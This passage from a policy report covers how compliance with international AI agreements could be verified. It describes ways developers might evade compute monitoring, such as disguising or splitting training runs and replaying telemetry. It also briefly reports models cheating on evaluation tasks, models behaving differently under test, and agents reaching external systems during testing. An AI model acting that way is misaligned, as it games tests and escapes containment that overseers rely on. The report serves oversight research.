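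The level of the cap therefore determines which methods can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above fixed limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit comes from Scher and colleagues, whose plan to halt AI advances would have to track chips because it could not rely on satellites to find a violator.

### Counting the chips

Frontier AI chips are easier to track than most industrial goods because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three firms supply their high-speed memory, and ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the lithography machines that pattern them. If these companies opened their production records to inspectors, a treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

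The chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters like the one in the example. The missing chips are probably scattered among many ordinary owners, but the records alone cannot rule out a large secret cluster, just as a plutonium balance with a wide margin of error cannot rule out a theft.

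Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips throughout their working lives, using identifiers that are hard to copy. Some of these checks could be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may have been busy. Governments do not yet use this method to enforce export controls, but they could build it with existing technology, and it reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

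### What are the chips doing?

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. But each company has records only for its own customers, so a developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting it among several companies. A developer that uses its own data centres has no such billing records.

A chip also reports its own temperature, clock speed and power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) applied a classifier to these readings to tell training from inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on average across 20 kinds of disguise, but only 42.6 per cent of the time against the hardest one.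 A more serious weakness is that the developer controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones while the chip does something else.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier used only the power draw to distinguish training, inference and other computing, with 97 per cent accuracy even for models that were not in its training data. When they disguised training as inference, the classifier still detected most attempts, although its detection rate for the most difficult disguise was only 48 to 88 per cent until they added another rule.

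These results come from one chip in a laboratory. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published two months later, also relied on measurements from an H200. In a real data centre, inspectors would have to install the sensors and make sure nobody tampered with them.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be more practical. Thousands of chips in a training run usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a detector looking for this rhythm caught most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but the developer needed 93 per cent more compute to get an equally good model. In the example above, that would lengthen the run from 29 days to 56, giving inspectors more time to catch it.

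Inspectors would need to measure training as well as recognise it, because a treaty with a cap allows smaller runs. They could compare the total computation a developer declares with the amount its chips could have done, estimated from their power use. As with a nuclear material balance, a small percentage error in a large total could hide a significant amount. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the estimate were off by 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a developer could hide 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost two-thirds of the cap.

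Inspectors could reduce that uncertainty by checking the declarations. A developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training, so inspectors could choose an interval at random and rerun it on trusted chips to see if it produces the next copy. But a developer might invent a training history that passes the test, and researchers are still working on ways to prevent this. Inspectors could also record the data moving between chips, though the most thorough version of this requires new networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to log a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust, but it does not try to find undeclared chips.

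The most ambitious idea is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the code and data it has run. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an approved program examine encrypted data without showing it to the tester. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. However, chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. If a design flaw were discovered after manufacture, millions of chips might have to be replaced under a treaty, and Baker and colleagues put the price of four million H100s at $120 billion.

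Chips that reliably count their own operations are further off. Existing chips have counters, but engineers built them to find faults, not to catch a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Countries that want a compute cap sooner will have to enforce it without these chips.

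### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can do much of this work without new technology. They can count racks, compare serial numbers with a register and visit a data centre during construction to look for hidden rooms. Uppsala University (2026) found that, in past arms control agreements, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that checked each other directly. It suggests the same division of labour for AI, with continuous monitoring of compute and site visits as a backup.

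Employees may know about a violation long before an inspector does. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, so that an employer cannot easily keep a potential whistleblower away from them. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and check their accounts for contradictions.

Both methods are ready to use, but their reliability is unknown. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault in at least 90 per cent of cases, and that 57 to 67 per cent of them suffered retaliation. The cases cannot show how many employees knew about similar wrongdoing and stayed silent. A government running a secret project could also choose a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance. It will need fewer people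 as AI systems take over more of the research.

National intelligence agencies are another source of evidence, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. They can gather evidence without the suspect's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they got it, which makes it hard for a third country to judge.

### What a compute count misses

If all these methods worked, inspectors could be confident that no developer had exceeded 10²⁶ operations in a single run, but they could not infer from this how capable the resulting models were.

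Developers usually train a model further after its main run, for instance to make it better at programming. This takes much less compute. Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap of 10²³ operations for later training, which the cluster in the example would reach in about 42 minutes. Even 1,000 chips would need less than three days. Inspectors would need detailed records to find such a short run among a data centre's other work.

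A model can also gain abilities after training ends. If its developer or users let it use more compute on each problem, it may solve problems it could not solve before, with no new training run to declare. A developer could also train a smaller model on a more capable model's answers and avoid part of the cost of developing the same abilities from scratch.

Training methods also become more efficient. If an improvement halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a cap of 10²⁶ allows what would once have taken 2 × 10²⁶. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve its effect, and each reduction would make it possible for smaller, less visible data centres to break it.

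A treaty might try to restrict the research that leads to these improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than comparable activities in the past, since only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. It suggests monitoring scientific publications, as the IAEA does, and using search warrants approved by an international judge. But publications will not reveal research that a company keeps to itself, and it seems very unlikely that either Washington or Beijing would accept such warrants soon.

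The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, regards the whole approach as a category error because arms control counts and limits weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology for which countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against capping AI capability by counting chips. It is less convincing against a duty to declare very large training runs, because other governments could use the declarations as a warning even if they learned little from them about the finished model.

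### Capability tests have no agreed unit

A rule could address danger directly by prohibiting the release of a model that can do certain things, such as help an amateur build a biological weapon. Evaluators would need access to the model, and the developer would have to prove that the version it released was the one the evaluators tested. Neither is especially difficult if the developer cooperates, but deciding which test results count as dangerous is harder. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, but there is no comparable threshold for AI capability.

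METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" is one of the few measures of AI capability with an ordinary unit, hours. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a rule required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on the scoring method, even if nobody misreported anything.

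The software around a model can matter just as much. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the task. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its competitors. A regulator worried about misuse should probably give more weight to the higher one, because it is closer to what a capable user could achieve.

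Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have an ability that the evaluators failed to bring out.

A standards body could settle some of these questions by fixing the tasks, the software, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, which would make results comparable and let an inspector repeat the test. The threshold would still be partly arbitrary, but so is the IAEA's, which inspectors have used for decades. However, a fixed AI test loses its value as models improve or developers train for it, while the properties of plutonium do not change. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recommends starting with an agreement on what each party will show inspectors, including the weights, code, training data and logs.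 Governments could negotiate that before they agree on a threshold.

### Security, containment and incidents

A developer holds nearly all the evidence of whether its laboratory follows rules about everyday conduct. Inspectors can obtain it through document audits, evaluators who work inside the company, or surprise checks. These methods require the right to enter the company but no new hardware.

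A document audit is the cheapest and least intrusive way to check compliance, but it mostly shows what a company has written down, and the company has weeks to prepare.

Some developers have pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who could watch a company's procedures in use. With read-only access to network settings and the logs of AI agents, they could see whether a test system was cut off from the internet when the test began. They would also hear about problems informally from staff. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, and the company could steer them away from its most sensitive projects. Rotating the evaluators would help keep them independent, and a right to choose which projects to examine would make them harder to steer.

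Surprise checks suit rules with a clear pass mark. An inspector could arrive unannounced, ask for a shutdown during a live test and time it. Random return visits were part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, though the effect might differ in an AI laboratory. An inspector sees only what happens on the day of the visit, so would usually miss a failure that occurs once a month. For containment, the best arrangement is probably continuous access to logs, with occasional surprise drills to test whether the logs are accurate.

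To test security, inspectors could hire specialists to try to steal a dummy file that the developer protects in the same way as its real weights. A successful theft would reveal a specific weakness for the developer to fix, but a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might succeed even if the specialists fail.

Incident reports are hard to verify because inspectors must find incidents that a developer has withheld. Inspectors could compare a random sample of agents' logs with the incidents the developer has reported. If a company finds an AI agent in its network and complains to the regulator, the regulator can also check whether the developer reported the same event. This second check works only for incidents that someone outside the developer notices.

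### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

All these methods give inspectors information that the developer or its government might prefer to keep secret. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see this as a general obstacle to arms control. A state must be transparent enough for its rival to know that it is complying, but that transparency may also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that new technology does not necessarily make agreements easier, because it can improve espionage as well as monitoring.

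*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, applies this argument to AI and begins with a dispute from early 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Science could not settle the number, because it depended on how much uncertainty the Americans could accept and how many opportunities for spying the Soviets could accept. They also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

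Daley expects a similar dispute over AI and thinks it could get worse as monitoring improves. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Even a simple series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, and could keep them until it had better AI to analyse them.

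A government that fears spying will allow less monitoring, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification cannot work.

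Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected party check what information leaves the building. He also recommends that governments and companies test these systems jointly before negotiating positions become fixed. A group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley accepts that some information will always leak and that better sensors cannot make parties cooperate if they have no interest in doing so.

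Two weeks before Daley's article, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) made nearly the opposite case. It proposes that the United States and China station inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to buildings, code, internal messages and computer logs. These inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified with power meters, such as limits on later training. It argues that little secrecy would be lost, because staff move between companies and foreign spies can probably steal most of the important secrets anyway.

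*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is a useful reminder that governments need not wait for perfect chips, but its argument about secrecy goes too far. Stealing documents takes time and may fail, whereas an inspector with a company password could read them all within hours. The paper points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Reading a laboratory's code is riskier because it might teach a competitor how to train the laboratory's model, whereas counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one. Some companies also do military work on the same computers. Inspections this broad seem more realistic for a home government checking its own developers than for two rivals checking each other.

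Another answer is to design the checks so that little can leak. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an online post, describes a draft by researcher Naci Cankaya for a "Glass Perimeter" around a data centre. A piece of glass with no electronics splits the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable and sends a copy of all the traffic to the inspectors' computer. That computer may send the inspectors only a number, a signature and a short fingerprint of each output, which does not reveal the content. The inspectors later choose outputs at random. Computers in a sealed room on the site then rerun the work that produced them, using the original input and model weights, and report only a verdict.

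The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of outputs. If 1 per cent of a data centre's outputs broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would miss them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This holds for a data centre of any size, provided each check reliably detects a violation. In theory, the design meets much of Daley's demand for filtering. But it is at an early stage, suits inference better than training, and cannot find a secret data centre.

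Daley's warning applies most strongly to agreements between rival powers about training, where inspectors have to examine valuable work in detail. It applies less to containment, because an inspector can time a shutdown or check for a network connection without seeing the model's weights. The table ranks the rules roughly from best to worst by how well inspectors could check them today if they had a legal right of access.

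| Rule | Main evidence and who holds it | How well can inspectors check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Evaluators' records and the public release date | Well for whether it happened, less well for its quality |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Developer's logs and complaints from victims | Well for known incidents, poorly for concealed ones |
| Containment during tests | Developer's network settings, logs and live drills | Fairly well with continuous access, poorly with a yearly audit |
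| Security of model weights | Developer's access records and trial attacks | Fairly well for safeguards, but nobody can prove the absence of theft |
| Declaration of very large data centres | Satellite images, power records and chip makers' sales | Fairly well above about 10 MW, if nobody hides them |
| Cap of about 10²⁶ operations per run | Developer's workload records, power meters and staff | Partly, because independent measurement is still experimental |
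| Limit on dangerous capabilities | Test results from developers and evaluators | Poorly, because results vary with the method and have no agreed threshold |
| Cap of 10²⁴ operations or less, or limits on later training | Developer's detailed records and chip registers | Poorly |
| Restrictions on AI research | Researchers, publications and internal documents | Very poorly |

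## Which design features would make a global frontier AI standards body effective?

A global frontier AI standards body would need rules that inspectors can check and that it can amend quickly. Home governments would have to make those rules binding on their developers, and assessors would need access that does not leak secrets. Developers should neither choose nor pay the assessors, and no single member should be able to block a finding. The body would also need gatekeepers that act on its findings, benefits that attract members, and the membership of both the United States and China. Each feature remedies a weakness in an existing regime, but some conflict. For example, the largest countries may not join a body that can outvote them.

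### A developer that refuses a test

Suppose the rules require every developer, before releasing a new model, to let outside evaluators test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Larkfield, an invented company, plans to release a model in six weeks. It refuses the test because the evaluators would have to use the model without its safeguards.

If the rule were part of an ISO-style standard, Larkfield's certifier could eventually suspend or withdraw its certificate. Larkfield could still release the model on schedule and would lose only the customers who insist on a certificate.

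Under a system like aviation's, the global body would certify countries, and Larkfield's own government would enforce the test. A willing regulator with licensing powers could forbid the release the same day. If the regulator did nothing, the global body would have to audit the country and publish its failings before other governments banned the country's AI products. ICAO published its warning about Thailand months after its audit, and with a similar delay, Larkfield's model would probably be on sale before the warning came out. The ban would also hurt every other developer in the country, which is unfair to them but gives them a reason to press their government to act.

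Under an IAEA-style treaty, international inspectors would report the refusal to a board of governors. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance about two months after the agency demanded a special inspection, but its first finding against Iran took about three years. A board that found against Larkfield's home country would then refer the case to the Security Council. If that country were the United States or China, it could veto any penalty.

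A gatekeeper ban would start with a published finding that Larkfield had refused the test. Cloud companies would then stop running the new model, and app stores would stop offering it. Google took about three months to act against Entrust after Entrust disclosed its faulty certificates, and an agreement made in advance could shorten such a delay to days. The ban would achieve much less if Larkfield ran the model in its own data centres and sold it directly to customers.

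The times in the table are rough guesses from these precedents.

| Model | Who acts | How fast | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO certification | Larkfield's certifier, then its customers | Months, perhaps not before the next yearly audit | Larkfield gives up the certificate and releases the model |
| Jurisdictional certification | The home regulator, then the global body and other countries | Days if the regulator is willing, otherwise many months | A large home country protects Larkfield |
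| IAEA-style referral | Inspectors, a board of governments, then the Security Council | Two months to several years for a finding | Governments protect an ally, or a permanent member uses its veto |
| Gatekeeper ban | Cloud companies, chip suppliers or governments that control markets | Days to months | Larkfield has its own chips, or the gatekeeper profits from Larkfield |

A global body should rely first on a willing home regulator, which could stop a release with the least delay and disruption. Gatekeepers are the best backup if the regulator does not act.

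### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues have detailed how the aviation pattern could apply to AI. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards and certify countries rather than companies or models. To earn a certificate, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Reviewers would probably also judge whether the country's system works in practice, as the FATF's reviewers do.

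The standards could require each country to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first to train or release any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations, for example 10²⁴, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator beforehand. Companies that do large-scale training would need the second, which would depend on their security and past compliance. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies and would risk losing their own licence if they did.

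Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and models to those countries. The import ban looks too broad to be practical. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car part, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Banning only AI services from uncertified countries, combined with the limits on chip exports, would be easier to enforce and would still hurt those countries.

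The main advantage of certifying countries is that most secrets stay within each country. The IAIO's staff would examine the regulator, and only the regulator would examine the developer. Countries without enough expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, but would still have to impose penalties themselves. The drawback is that the IAIO would learn little directly about the most advanced laboratories. A regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could show its reviewers good laws and orderly records even if its oversight was weak.

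There is some evidence that this kind of system works. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose several thousandfold. Better aircraft probably explain much of the decline. They also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is more direct, although governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

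### Two treaties built around training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would allow large training runs only on certain conditions. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. If the developer could not convince the institutes that the model posed no unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

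This design would deal well with Larkfield, because a developer that refuses a test cannot convince anyone. It also builds on existing institutes. But Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so the institutes would have to make expensive and politically sensitive decisions on incomplete evidence. Some tests also require security clearance, so a country's own institute may be the only one able to examine its developers closely. The other institutes would then have to trust its results, and Scholefield and colleagues do not say how the institutes would settle a disagreement.

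Scher and colleagues would go much further and halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in writing before they start, and a technical body can pause a run later if the model shows worrying abilities. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² operations. Every country must move its larger clusters to declared sites within 120 days.

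The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent, just as they don't have to for an undeclared enrichment plant.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, so neither could be forced to pause one of its own laboratories. To restrain the other, each would rely on its power to withhold approval from the other's training runs, its intelligence services and the threat of retaliation. That may be realistic for two rivals, but other countries would have to accept limits set by a council on which they had no vote. The coalition would deny advanced AI chips to countries that stayed out, and could escalate from sanctions to directly disrupting a project. Scher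 and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist and suggest starting with transparency measures.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It set the threshold for regulation at 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, according to Scholefield and colleagues. These proposals differ by a factor of 10,000, so a global body could not adopt a figure that experts already agree on.

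### Rules that inspectors can check and the body can change

Any compute threshold the members choose will soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in the three years ISO typically takes to write a standard.

Their draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. This is fast and limits the official's power, but a developer might have to abandon a very expensive training run because of one person's mistake. For less urgent changes, a two-thirds vote like ICAO's would better balance speed and consent. The treaty could set out the basic duties and leave the numbers and test methods to annexes that members can amend by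 vote.

Requiring unanimity would be a mistake. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five security agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies that need export controls. After invading Ukraine, Russia used its position as a member to impede updates to the lists, and other members had to introduce controls outside the arrangement. They also have no formal way to expel Russia.

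Precise rules also have a drawback. An inspector can easily check that a developer shuts down an agent within two minutes, but the developer could pass that test and still run a dangerous laboratory. Alternatively, the developer could present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its risks stay below a set level. A safety case can cover dangers that the rule-makers did not foresee, but somebody has to judge the argument. The body could use precise rules for containment and incident reporting, where a breach should have automatic consequences, and safety cases for decisions about release.

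### National law, access and assessors

Home governments would have to write the body's rules into national law. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 act and for the Montreal Protocol by amending its Clean Air Act. This route uses existing courts and gives companies a way to appeal, but it also leaves a government free to be lenient with a company it regards as a national asset. The global body should therefore check a random sample of each national regulator's cases itself, in addition to reviewing the regulator.

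Those checks would put secrets at risk. Trager and colleagues point out that inspectors may learn a developer's methods and that hackers may steal the data inspectors store. The IAEA had a similar problem when governments began giving it intelligence about secret nuclear sites. It let only a few staff see the material, punished leaks and allowed governments to brief the Director General privately.

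An AI body could adopt the same precautions and leave the most sensitive tests to security-cleared evaluators from the home country. The body's staff would choose the test, watch the procedure and see the result. This would protect the model's weights but make the finding less independent, because the evaluators work for a government that may want the model to pass.

Wasil and colleagues expect countries to allow more transparency, including closer inspection, if they come to see AI as more dangerous. Their account of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, suggests that costs and trust matter as well. The first treaty let inspectors watch certain sites around the clock, while its successor, New START, relied more on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Continuous monitoring was expensive, and the two countries by then trusted each other more.

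The body could choose the assessors itself and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, much as the Gujarat experiment paid pollution auditors from a central fund. Finding enough assessors would be difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or did so recently. A ban on all former employees would leave too few candidates, but a rule against assessing a former employer within two years of leaving would exclude far fewer people.

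The work also has to appeal to people who could earn much more at an AI developer. Wasil and colleagues quote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy, which warned that an agency that only policed would have trouble recruiting. They suggest that an AI body may likewise need a more constructive mission. Research on better tests would be a sensible choice, since the body needs them anyway.

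### Findings that no member can block

No country has a veto on the IAEA's Board, but 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to Wasil and colleagues. An AI body could likewise reserve seats for countries with frontier developers. Smaller countries would resent the privilege, but the leading AI countries might not join without it.

Washington and Beijing might still refuse to join a body in which other governments could condemn them. One possible compromise is for a technical panel to decide whether Larkfield had refused the test, and for member governments other than Larkfield's own to vote on the response. Critics would find it hard to dismiss such a narrow finding as political, and gatekeepers could act on it even if the governments could not agree. This works only for specific rules. A panel deciding whether a model poses an unacceptable risk would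 be making a political choice, whatever its members' qualifications.

### Who could shut a developer out?

The chip industry is so concentrated that a handful of governments could cut off a developer's supply. But a developer that already owns enough chips could keep working for years. A chip ban would therefore threaten its next generation of models but do little to stop Larkfield's release.

Cloud companies can act faster because they can switch off computing power that a developer is already using. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to adapt banking's "know your customer" rules so that cloud companies would identify their customers and report risky ones. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest clouds, also develop AI models and have invested in other developers. A cloud company that cuts off a developer it partly owns loses a customer and part of its investment,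 so the law would need to require it to act and impose a large fine if it didn't.

Governments can also keep an untested model out of their markets, but this does not stop the developer from using it internally. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it and none of these gatekeepers can do much, so rules for open-weight models have to take effect before release.

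Insurers could cover only developers with a clean report from the standards body. That would add some pressure to comply, at little public cost, although the richest developers could go without insurance.

Gatekeepers would find it easier to act if the body published a scale of penalties in advance. Larkfield could first face a ban on the untested model, then a stop on new chips, and finally the loss of cloud services. Each penalty would end when Larkfield took the test. The company should also be able to appeal to an independent panel within days, an option Entrust lacked when browser makers stopped trusting it.

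### Reasons to join

Treaties often combine rewards for members with threats against outsiders. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. An AI body could offer poorer countries computing power, safe models and help with testing. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. But members would have to share carefully, since a model provided for use in hospitals might also be used for hacking.

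The United States and China do not need such help. The main benefit of membership for them would be better information about each other's activities, and perhaps less pressure to take risks to stay ahead. Whether that is enough to persuade them to join depends on how much each fears an accident compared with falling behind. Their membership is therefore the hardest feature to obtain, and good treaty drafting can do little to secure it.

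### Is one global body the right answer?

Some critics object that AI is too unlike nuclear material for the IAEA to be a useful model. A thief can copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium, and run them with far less computing power than it took to train them. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, while the leading AI countries mainly compete with each other. These differences are good reasons not to copy the IAEA's dependence on the Security Council. They do not rule out inspections, because inspectors can still examine chips and visit laboratories, but they do mean that a standards body has to act before dangerous weights spread.

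Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, propose several overlapping institutions instead, with different groups of countries joining different initiatives, as they do on climate change. This would be quicker to arrange than a global treaty, and if one institution failed, the others could continue. The climate example is discouraging, though, because global emissions have kept rising under that arrangement. Aviation is a better example, because ICAO, the FAA and the EU all judge safety separately but use ICAO's standards as a common baseline.

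Several bodies could write AI standards and test models without much harm. Competing findings would do more harm, because Larkfield could point to whichever institution had cleared it. Members could avoid this with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour this approach for AI, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The convention could set out from the start which body makes findings on which rules.

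Shutting AI products out of a market might also breach trade law. Trager and colleagues think such restrictions could probably be lawful because WTO agreements contain exceptions for safety and national security. Under the safety exception, judges would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Basing the restrictions on an international standard would help justify them.

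Certifying whole countries creates a legal problem. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles, partly because the ban excluded shrimp from boats that used the right equipment but came from uncertified countries. A ban on all AI from an uncertified country would also exclude careful developers there. The United States won a later round of the dispute after making its rules more flexible. An AI body could likewise let developers in uncertified countries apply for direct inspection, although this would weaken the pressure on their governments.

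The fear that rules will protect the leading companies is reasonable. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and security audits over far more revenue than a small one, and the body would depend on the leading laboratories for expertise. A high compute threshold exempts most small companies, and a levy based on compute would make the largest developers pay most of the costs. The risk grows as the threshold falls. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, even a medium-sized training run could use only methods on the approved list, so a newcomer with a better idea would need permission to try it. They chose this restriction to stop progress in training methods, but a body with more modest aims should avoid it.

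The body could also limit the leading companies' influence over its standards. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Timber companies can help write the rules but cannot outvote everyone else. A similar arrangement for AI would still need independent members with enough technical knowledge to challenge developers' claims.

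A body without China could be set up sooner. Trager and colleagues note that a club of friendly countries would share information more readily, but that countries outside it would be less likely to see its standards as legitimate or follow them. If the club also cut off China's chip supply, China would have even more reason to build its own supply chain and perhaps a rival body. Countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly because the market outside it was shrinking, but China is so large that a club couldn't count on the same pressure.

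China's absence matters more for some rules than for others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American support for a compute cap would therefore probably not last without China's participation. Containment and incident reporting reduce a developer's lead much less, and they protect the countries that adopt them from accidents at their own laboratories even if no other country does the same. A club of countries could begin with those two rules, publish its test methods and admit any country that met the rules.

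## How far do the bodies proposed in 2026 meet these requirements?

None of the bodies proposed in 2026 would carry out all five steps of enforcement across borders. Most proposals describe rules and tests but do not say what would happen to a developer that refused to comply. The plan with the clearest penalty came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and relied on American law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now preparing a version without that law. In early December 2026, governments still held nearly all the power to compel developers and mostly used it separately.

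### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models before release. AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. According to TechCentral, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Evaluators would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but not start-ups or academic systems.

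The second stage would include all five steps and would enforce its requirements by controlling access to the American market. Larkfield, the invented company that refuses a biological weapons test, could not sell its model in the United States until it took the test. But the review would begin only when a model was nearly ready for sale. In several of the 2026 incidents, agents reached external systems while developers were still testing them, so a review in the last month before sale would have come too late. The review would also miss any model that a developer kept for its own use.

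Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The US government could block a Chinese company's service, but it could not easily stop Americans from downloading a model whose weights are public. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, published the weights of its latest model, and its founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI more secure.

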